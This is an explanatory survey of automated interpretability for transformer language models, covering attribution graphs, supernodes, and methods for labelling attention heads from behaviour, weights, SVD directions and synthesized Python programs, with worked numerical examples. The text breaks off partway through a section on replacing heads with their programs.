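# Automated explanation of attention heads, circuits and attribution graphs

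## What are attention heads, circuits and attribution graphs, and what about them needs explaining?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out and describe it in terms a person can follow. For a large language model, researchers split the model's internal activity into parts that seem to represent something, then trace how those parts affect one another to produce an output. There are far too many parts for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers have language models write the descriptions, a practice usually called automated interpretability.

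Automatically describing single parts of a model is routine, but describing how the parts interact is much less settled. This includes what an attention head carries from one word to another, what a feature contributes to later features, and how a chain of features leads to an answer. Most of the direct evidence on automating these descriptions dates from late 2025 and 2026 and comes from small open models and a few tasks.

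### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. They split text into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and output new tokens one at a time. At every token position, a transformer has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means the token is more probable.

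Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately with a large set of neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The query-key (QK) part of a head compares the current position with the earlier ones and gives each a weight. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the copying is linear, so doubling something at the source doubles what the head copies to the destination.

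A circuit is the part of the model's computation that accounts for a given behaviour, described as components and the connections between them. Researchers can draw circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, but components of that size do many unrelated things across different texts. Most single neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network on the model's activity, in a way that pushes nearly all its units to zero at any moment. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual width as at least 32 times that of the input. The units of this second network are called features, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing.

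### How a single feature gets its label

A new feature is identified only by an index number. To work out what it represents, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where the feature is active, and look at the passages where it is most active, usually alongside the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses. A person can write a label from this material, or a language model can act as the explainer and write one. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) gave the language model Claude the 25 passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked for a description.

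A feature's label depends a good deal on the information given to the explainer. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a change to the labelling on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The older method gave the explainer only passages and activity values, and one feature of Gemma-2-2B (a small open model from Google) received a label that mixed locations, political words and code. When the prompt also listed the tokens the feature promotes, the label became "cities". Another feature was originally labelled "citation numbers". The new prompt listed the tokens that come right after the feature's peak activity, all of which were "8", and the label became "say 8". Labels of the form "say X" recur throughout the work on circuits and mark features that push the model towards a particular next token. Lin offers these as examples, without a systematic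 score, and acknowledges that the method may miss patterns that extend over longer passages.

A second language model, the judge, can test a label by predicting the feature's activity from it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) sets out three such tests:

- In simulation, the judge reads the label and a set of texts and predicts the feature's activity on each text, from 0 to 10.
- In detection, it sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that do not.
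- In fuzzing, it sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a fuzzing example whose label is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The judge should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. In the 2026 paper, the detection and fuzzing scores are areas under a curve (AUC). Each score is the chance that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing earns 0.5. These scores need careful interpretation because the 2026 paper's main finding is that choices in the pipeline dominate their variance, and Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate labels is an open question.

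All three tests also check whether a label predicts when the feature is active, so a label can do well on them without describing what the feature does to the rest of the model.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph provides that second part for one prompt at a time. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs, and its weighted edges estimate how much each node contributed to another. The version in general use comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

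The method begins by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder takes in what enters an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the layer. A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of feature-finding network, instead reconstructs the same activity it takes in. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph, because one feature can replace a chain of near-copies that pass the same signal to later layers. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input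 to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

When the largest transcoder replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 percent of a varied set of test prompts, which the researchers had chosen to exclude easy predictions. To match the original more closely, they adapt the replacement to the prompt they are studying. At each layer and position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's output exactly, but it does so by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

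Freezing these quantities pays off in the next step, because everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is now linear. Take the simplest case, two features at the same token position, with the source in an earlier layer and no attention head in between. Let *a* be the activity of the source feature, **d** the vector it writes to the residual stream (its decoder vector), and **e** the vector with which the target feature reads the stream (its encoder vector). Then:

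edge weight = *a* × (**d** · **e**)

The dot product measures how far the direction the source writes in matches the direction the target reads. It is the same for every prompt, while *a* changes with the prompt; Dunefsky and colleagues stress this split into an input-invariant and an input-dependent factor. If the source has activity 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the edge is 0.6. When the signal travels through an attention head, the formula gains the attention weight *p* and the head's output-value matrix:

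edge weight = *a* × *p* × (OV**d** · **e**)

The full edge is the sum of all such linear routes between the two features. For a cross-layer transcoder, this sum includes the separate decoder vectors for each layer in between. The edges into a feature sum to its activity before the threshold that determines whether it switches on. Because *p* is a fixed number here, the graph shows what a head carried across but not why the head attended there.

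The software needs one backward pass through the model for each target node. The result is too big to read: even a short prompt can give millions of edges, and as Der and colleagues point out, the node count grows with the length of the text. So the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled weights, the influence of any node on any other, over paths of every length, is

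B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence. They then do the same for edges, with a threshold of about 98 percent. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. The authors call the thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the default of 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27.

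### How much of the computation the graph covers

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence that starts at them is unexplained. Two scores measure how serious this is. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from nodes other than error nodes, given as a weighted average in which nodes with more influence on the output count more.

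Suppose a graph's output takes 90 percent of its input from one feature and 10 percent from an error node, and the feature takes half its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.9, so it is (0.9 + 0.45) / 1.9, or about 0.71. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for paths that run from an error node through a feature to the output, which replacement doesn't count.

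Real graphs show the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues report scores for the phrase "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Per-layer transcoders of the same total size reached nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Scores also depend on which nodes count as explained. When researchers score a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Neuronpedia's variant, which counts a feature as explained only if someone has put it into a group. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same conventions.

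Neither score shows that the original model works the way the graph indicates. To test that, researchers use steering, which means changing the activity of chosen features in the original model and observing what follows. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Agreement was reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers, which is a reason to trust short stretches of a graph more than long ones.

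### How people read the Dallas graph

In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

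The researchers computed the graph, looked at the passages that activated its features, and sorted the features into groups by hand. A group that responded to Dallas fed a group for Texas, which fed a group labelled "say Austin", whose features promote the token "Austin". A second path ran from features for the word "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas. The researchers concluded that the model does real two-step reasoning alongside shortcut reasoning on this prompt.

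After fixing the feature labels and groups, they tested this interpretation on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

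Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge is almost bound to pass a steering test with attention frozen, because the test measures the same fixed weights as the graph. The weakening of Texas features along with Dallas features is therefore weak evidence. The changed answers are much better evidence, because the way the graph is built does not guarantee them.

In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report a similar result in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, while other paths go straight from Dallas to Austin. Outside researchers can check such graphs using free software, announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that traces circuits in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.2-1B,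 another small open model.

The Dallas graph is a favourable case, though. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. The joint review adds that error nodes often hide the important circuits, and that each graph traces only one run. The Dallas graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin on that run, but only indirectly how it stores state capitals in general.

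### Why people group nodes into supernodes

"Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" each name a supernode, a group of features that the researchers treat as playing one role. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes play nearly the same role. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so treating them as one node loses little.

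Grouping is needed partly because transcoders tend to break a concept into narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. What a person would call the "say during" feature exists only as a group of features, with different members active on different prompts.

The researchers grouped features differently depending on the question, sometimes by the texts that activate them, sometimes by the tokens they promote, and sometimes by their edges in the graph. In general they wanted members that reinforce one another and push later nodes in the same direction. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because it played the same role on that prompt as the others in its group. They tried clustering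 features automatically, by decoder vector and by the pattern of edges, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They therefore grouped the features in the published diagrams by hand, which takes considerable time and which they describe as subjective. They did not measure how coherent the groups were, and left readers to judge.

### Four things one may want explained

The Dallas example contains four different objects of explanation, and a good description of one can be useless for another.

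Explaining an attention head means saying where it attends and what it copies. The attribution graph does not show this, because heads are not nodes in it. Their effects are included in the edges, such as those that carry information about Dallas to the last word of the prompt.

The ordinary label for a feature describes the text on which it is active, but not which other features activate it or which ones it promotes or suppresses. For example, the label "digital" is correct for the three features in the acronym prompt, but it doesn't show that they supply the letter D there.

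Before naming a group of nodes, someone has to decide which features belong together on the prompt, and a fluent name can make a poor grouping look sensible.

An explanation of an attribution graph needs to connect the steps along the whole path from prompt to output, including the parallel routes, and show where the gaps are. "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then names the capital of Texas" fairly describes one route through the graph, but it omits the parallel shortcut, the error nodes, and everything that pruning removed.

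## Can a language model say in words what an attention head does?

Attention heads have no nodes in an attribution graph, so researchers have to label them separately. Language models can write these labels, and for many heads the labels fit the evidence in the prompt, but each published method covers only part of what a head does. Few researchers have tried labelling heads this way. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 16 studies that describe parts of language models in words, and only two deal with attention heads. Neo and colleagues label heads from their behaviour on text, while Elhelo and Geva label them from their weights.

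### Why heads are harder to label than features

Researchers usually label a feature using its single activity value at each token, but an attention head has no such value. At each position, a head produces one attention weight for that position and one for each earlier position, which adds up to 5,050 weights over a 100-token passage. It also writes a vector to the residual stream at each position. The weights at each position add up to 1, so a head attends somewhere even on text where it contributes nothing useful. Researchers therefore have to define "active" before they can ask what makes a head active, and the label depends on the definition they choose.

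Heads also tend to have more than one function. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a series and also completes acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points". A label based on number sequences alone would miss the acronyms. Some functions are also spread across several heads. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), about 25 percent of the attention units its method learned span multiple heads, so a description of one head covers only part of what such a unit does.

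### Earlier descriptions of heads

Early studies assigned heads to roles from a fixed list. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) tested the heads of Google's early language model BERT for each role separately, so one head could have several. On average across four tasks, 70.9 percent of the heads that followed syntactic relations also counted as "local" heads, which attend to nearby words.

Later methods gave heads free-text labels. Gandelsman and colleagues developed TEXTSPAN, which produces a ranked list of descriptive phrases for each head in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. *DeAR* (2026) uses TEXTSPAN to pick out heads for colour, shape, texture and location, but still needs a "mixed" category for heads that are neither specialists nor generalists. In *Attention Lens* (2023), Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues trained a separate readout for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI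 model. Each readout turns its head's output on a prompt into a list of tokens. Together the readouts have about 5.5 billion parameters, while the model itself has about 160 million. The researchers left quantitative evaluation to future work.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 144 heads by hand in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of each attention layer and measured how much of each feature's decoder vector belongs to each head. They then examined the ten features most attributable to each head and estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads perform several unrelated tasks.

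### Labels from behaviour

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, get round the missing activity value by measuring each head through a neuron that it drives. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used GPT-4 as both explainer and judge. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find neurons that predict a particular token. Every neuron writes in a fixed direction, and the researchers compare that direction with each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token). They keep the 40 neurons with the closest match in each of the last five layers. A neuron that best matches "as" is the "as" neuron.
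2. Run 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large and varied text collection, and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most. Cut each prompt from the beginning for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80 percent of its activity, and drop any that still exceed 100 tokens.
3. Find the heads responsible. The dot product of a head's output with the neuron's input weights measures how strongly the head drives the neuron. A head counts as active on a prompt if this value is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
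4. Take the heads that are active on 25 to 75 percent of the prompts. For each one, show GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and ask what makes the head active.
5. Collect 10 new prompts that strongly activate the neuron. Give GPT-4 the label alone and ask, for each prompt, whether the head is active.

One head activates the "as" neuron on "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not on "other kinds of work, such as" or "whatever he wants so long as". GPT-4 describes the head as active when the text refers to an approximate point in time, a potential range, or a comparison with a speed or level. Neo and colleagues describe it as active in phrases of the form "as (adjective) as". Both descriptions fit the four examples, but only the second would cover "as funny as".

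Each label describes how one head affects one neuron. Two heads activate the "number" neuron, one for rankings such as "peaked at number one" and the other for identification numbers such as "passport number". Their labels don't describe how these heads affect other neurons.

The score for a label needs some care. Neo and colleagues define it as the mean of the true positive rate (the share of active prompts that GPT-4 calls active) and the true negative rate (the share of inactive prompts that it calls inactive). Suppose 2 of the 10 test prompts are active, and GPT-4 finds both but also calls 2 of the 8 inactive ones active. The score is then

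(2/2 + 6/8) / 2 = 0.875

The formula printed in the paper has different denominators. It divides by the number of prompts that GPT-4 called active or inactive, not by the number that really were, so the same answers earn

(2/4 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.75

The difference matters most for a useless label. If GPT-4 calls all 10 prompts inactive, the definition in the text gives 0.5, the same as guessing. Under the printed formula, the first fraction is 0/0. When a fraction is undefined, Neo and colleagues use the other one alone, which here gives 8/10, or 0.8, so the useless label would score higher than the useful one. This rule suggests that they computed the scores with the printed formula. They exclude test sets in which all the prompts belong to one class, so the rates in the text could never be undefined and would not need the rule.

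The average result is modest with either formula. The mean score was 0.575 when GPT-4 wrote labels from 20 prompts, 0.571 with 10 and 0.565 with 30. All the models tested, including smaller versions of GPT-2 and two Pythia models (an open family built for research), scored above a random baseline, and some heads scored much higher than the average. But 10 test prompts are very few for judging any one head. In the example above, missing one of the two active prompts would lower the score from 0.875 to 0.625.

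Neo and colleagues also ablated heads and measured the probability of the neuron's token. That probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on the others, and the difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2. The drops were small, possibly because other heads do the same work or take over when one is missing. The result supports the measure of activity more than GPT-4's wording, since a head could help predict the token even if its label were badly worded.

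GPT-4 did worst on heads that respond to repetition. Some heads were active only when a phrase from earlier in the prompt recurred, such as "shell out huge amounts of money to go there", a pattern researchers call induction. The prompts that activate such a head each repeat a different phrase, so they share no words or topic, and GPT-4 wrote that the head responds to "a more complex context" or attributed its activity to the prompt's length. A rule about positions describes such a head better than a topic does, which is one advantage of describing heads with programs, as *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does.

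The procedure also leaves out heads that are active only in rare contexts. A head that drives the neuron on 4 of the neuron's top 20 prompts falls below the 25 percent minimum and gets no label. A head whose context never appears among those 20 prompts isn't detected.

### Labels from weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, do without prompts. Their method, MAPS, relies on the fact that a head copies linearly once its attention pattern is fixed. They can therefore work out in advance which output tokens a head would promote after attending to any token in the vocabulary:

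M = E × OV × U

E holds one embedding per vocabulary token, OV is the head's output-value matrix, and U converts a residual-stream vector into logits. The entry of M in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" measures how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". For all but one of their models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer.

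M has a row and a column for every token, about 50,000 of each in GPT-2, so nobody can read it whole. One way in is to test for a known relation. Elhelo and Geva collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to antonym and English to Spanish, and scored each head on each relation:

relation score = (pairs whose second word is among the top *k* tokens in the first word's row) / (all pairs)

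For most relations, *k* is 10, or 25 in Llama models because of their larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 percent. In Pythia 12B, the country-to-capital set has 32 pairs, so five correct capitals are enough. The best head in that model gets 31 of the 32 right, or 97 percent. Random matrices hardly ever reach the threshold. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 real heads implemented at least one relation, compared with 5 random matrices. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

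Relation scores can only find relations that someone has listed. To describe a head without such a list, Elhelo and Geva measure how much its output-value matrix lengthens or shortens each token's embedding. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratio of new length to old, list the five tokens that the head maps each one to most strongly, and ask GPT-4o to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear". One head in Pythia 6.9B mapped "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". GPT-4o described the pattern as linking time periods to longer ones.

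GPT-4o found a pattern in 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers but 20 to 60 percent in the early and last layers. Early heads may work with information that single output tokens cannot express, in which case this method could not describe them.

Elhelo and Geva compared the relation scores, which they computed from the weights, with scores for what the heads do when the model runs. They gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether the head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 for the country-to-capital relation. For the word-to-last-letter relation, the correlation was 0.67 when they forced the head to attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend freely.

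They also switched off heads in order of relation score, up to 150 at a time in most models. In Pythia 12B, removing country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97 percent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 percent. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed. Removing the heads for turning adjectives into comparatives had a less specific effect, since accuracy on control tasks also fell, from 92 to 63 percent. Because the test removes many heads together, it supports the ranking as a whole but provides little evidence about any single head.

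Neither experiment tests GPT-4o's wording. To test that, five graduate students rated its answers for 272 heads. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80 percent of cases, and in 87 percent of its errors it described a pattern that the raters could not see. If it described the sampled heads at the overall rate of 62 percent, more than a quarter of its descriptions were of patterns the raters could not see. It did much better on heads with a visible pattern. It described 95 percent of them, and the raters called fewer than 2 percent of the descriptions poor. But the raters compared descriptions with lists of tokens, so even a perfect rating would not show that a description predicts what the head does on real text. Neo and colleagues' test does check this, but only on a narrow set of prompts.

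### Heads with several jobs

Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. It recovered nearly all of them, along with dozens of other heads that copy names or supply capitals. It also found additional functions in every previously identified head. The earlier researchers had named heads, such as the "name mover", for what they did in the circuit under study, and had not noticed their other functions.

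Whether this gets worse in larger models is unclear. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that larger models pack more functions into each head. Elhelo and Geva's counts are evidence against that. They sorted the 20 relations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Among heads that implemented at least one relation, 38 percent in GPT-2 XL fell into more than one category, compared with 11 percent in Llama-3.1 70B. The figure was also 11 percent in the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, so the design of the Llama models may matter more than their size. A list of 20 relations will also miss most of what a head could do, so a head with one listed function and five unlisted ones is counted as having one.

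The form of the label adds to the problem. Elhelo and Geva ask GPT-4o for one sentence on the clearest patterns in the 30 most affected tokens, which leaves little room for a minor function. Reading weights doesn't require finding text on which a rare function is active, but the label can still omit that function.

### What a head copies and when it copies it

MAPS uses only the output-value matrix, so its labels describe what a head would promote if it attended to a token. Whether it attends depends on the query-key part. For example, head 8.11 in GPT-2 Small has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it copied only 23 percent of the names. When the prompt first showed two names being repeated, it copied 92 percent. "Copies names" is a correct label for the head's output, but a reader couldn't use it to predict which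 of these prompts triggers the copying.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, label both parts of the head. They use singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces ordered by strength. For a head's query-key matrix, each piece consists of a direction **q** for the current position, a direction **k** for the earlier one and a strength λ. Let **h**₁ and **h**₂ be the residual-stream vectors at the current and earlier positions. Before scaling and normalisation, the attention score is

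λ₁(**q**₁ · **h**₁)(**k**₁ · **h**₂) + λ₂(**q**₂ · **h**₁)(**k**₂ · **h**₂) + …

A piece raises the score only if both tokens match their directions. The output-value matrix similarly splits into directions **v** that determine which content the head picks up from the earlier position.

This also solves the problem of defining activity. A direction, like a feature, has one value at each token, so the ordinary labelling method for features works on it. Cho and colleagues labelled the three strongest directions of each kind for every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In layer 11, head 25 has a **q** direction labelled as words for religious and cultural festivals, paired with a **k** direction for months, holidays and seasonal events. One of its **v** directions has a label about pumpkin spice and Halloween. According to these labels, the head attends from a festive word to an earlier seasonal one and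 picks up holiday content. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", for example, the head carries Halloween content to "pumpkin". Setting λ to zero for the festival pair weakened this attention, as expected from the labels. Other directions in the same head relate to location, so the head gets several labels, where older methods would have labelled it only a "Halloween head".

Labels for individual directions are scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted texts that really activate the direction with the share of activating texts that the judge finds. Random guessing would score 0.143. The festival labels score 0.93 or higher, but many directions score zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that those directions may represent something too abstract for labels based on literal words. The directions may instead have no compact meaning, and a zero score is consistent with either explanation. High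 scores don't prove that a label is right either, as the researchers warn, because earlier studies obtained plausible labels even for random features. The experiment on the head's attention is better evidence, but they show it for only a few examples and have labelled the heads of only one small model.

### Does a head carry the job in its label?

Saying that a head "selects addition" is a stronger claim than saying it "is active on addition problems". Researchers often support the stronger claim by showing that removing the head damages the behaviour, that they can read the relevant information from its output, and that restoring the output repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tests whether this evidence is enough. If a head's output carries the instruction to add, moving that output into a subtraction prompt should make the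 model add.

Quirke ran the test on heads from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One promising case came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems that add or subtract clock times. Removing five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, but by no more than about 1.6 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt reversed 82 percent of the damage from removing it. But further tests showed that the head was carrying general information about the source prompt, not specifically the instruction to add. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely, but moving the output from a prompt with the *same* operation made that prompt's answer about 3.8 times as likely, so the effect did not depend on a change of operation.

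None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failed transfer does not prove that no head carries such an instruction. The method detected transferable states in some control experiments, but under different conditions from the main test. Evidence from ablation therefore supports the label "this head matters for adding times" much better than "this head tells the model to add".

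## Can a short program stand in for an attention head?

Testing a prose label for a head requires a language model to read it and decide what the label predicts. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, a June 2026 preprint by Amiri Hayes, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas, avoids this step by describing each head with a short Python program. The program takes text and returns an attention pattern, so anyone can run it on a new sentence and compare the result with the head's own pattern. Researchers can also replace the head's attention in the model with the program's output. The programs come close to matching many heads in four small models, but they describe only where a head attends, and many of them are very simple.

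### From attention patterns to a program

A program's output is a table with one row and one column per token. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among the tokens of the passage, and its entries add up to 1. The real head produces a table of the same shape.

The researchers wrote programs for all 1,664 heads of BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2 Small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3.2-3B (672). BERT's heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, while heads in the other three attend only backwards. The procedure for each head has five steps:

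1. Run the model on passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and record the head's attention.
2. Keep the largest 2.5 percent of the attention weights and list them as pairs of tokens, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask the explainer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for Python functions that would reproduce the pattern. The functions may call standard tools for numerical work and for parsing grammar.
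4. Run the functions and score each one against the real attention. Code that fails to run gets the worst possible score.
5. Show the explainer the passages on which the top function did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on passages held back for the purpose.

The score in steps 4 and 5 is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If A is the real attention, Â the program's version and M the average of the two, then

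JSD = ½ KL(A ‖ M) + ½ KL(Â ‖ M)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Comparing each pattern with the average keeps the score finite when a program gives zero weight to a token the head attends to.

The whole library came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or nine cents per head. Earlier researchers extracted programs from transformers they had designed or trained for that purpose, whereas the four models here are ordinary pretrained ones.

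### A program run by hand

An example from an earlier stage of the project is short enough to work through on paper. Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, published three small programs in 2025, without saying whether a person or a language model wrote them. The comment on one of them describes it as spreading attention evenly over the upcoming punctuation in a sentence. In pseudocode:

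```
for each token:
    find all later tokens that contain a punctuation character
    if there are any, divide the attention equally among them
    if there are none, put all the attention on the token itself
add 0.0001 to every weight and rescale each row to add up to 1
```

Take the sentence "Yes, I do." and BERT's tokenizer, which adds a marker at the start and another at the end. Ignoring the tiny constant, the program predicts this pattern (the columns it leaves out are all zero):

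| Attending token | Attention to "," | Attention to "." | Attention to end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| , | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| I | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| do | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| end marker | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is surprising because the program treats the end marker as punctuation. BERT's tokenizer writes the marker in square brackets, which are on the program's list of punctuation characters. According to the comment, "do" should put all its attention on the full stop, but in the code it puts only half there. Running the code on one short sentence reveals this difference, which a reader would miss from the comment alone.

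### How closely the programs match

To report how well a program fits, the researchers use intersection over union (IoU). For each cell of the two tables they take the smaller weight and the larger weight, and then divide the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose that on the row for "do" a real head gives 0.8 to the full stop and 0.2 to the end marker, while the program gives 0.5 to each. The IoU for that row is (0.5 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.54, even though 70 percent of the attention is in the right place. In general, if a share *s* of the attention is in the right place, the IoU is *s* / (2 − *s*).

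The mean IoU was 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3.2-3B, which means roughly 82, 85 and 88 percent of the attention was in the right place. For all three models, the programs did much better than three simple baselines, in which every token attends to a random token, all tokens attend to the same random token, or attention is uniform. These means use the best program for each head from the whole library, which was often one the explainer had written for a different head. The explainer's own attempt at a head usually fitted less well, so a single attempt is less dependable than the means suggest.

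The paper reports that "a substantial fraction" of heads resisted description, scoring below 0.4, but gives no exact share. A score below 0.4 means that the best available program put less than about 57 percent of the attention in the right place. BERT did worst, with low scores for most of its heads. The researchers attribute this to its two-way attention, which gives a program more ways to go wrong.

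The rise from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-3B would be encouraging if it continued, and the researchers suggest that heads in larger models have narrower functions. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and in the paper's appendix they describe the matches in Llama-3.2-3B as "generally moderate" compared with those in GPT-2.

The researchers had the explainer sort the programs for GPT-2's heads into six categories. Programs based on syntax were more common in the middle layers, but a large share of heads, especially in the early layers, matched programs that attend mainly to the first token. A head may attend to the first token when it has nothing to contribute, so a program for such a head can be accurate and still reveal little about the head's function.

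### Replacing heads with their programs

Matching patterns show only a correlation, so the researchers also ran a causal test. While the model processed a text, they replaced a head's attention table with the output of that head's program and let the rest of the model run as usual. They started with the best-matched heads and measured how much worse the model performed as they replaced more of them.

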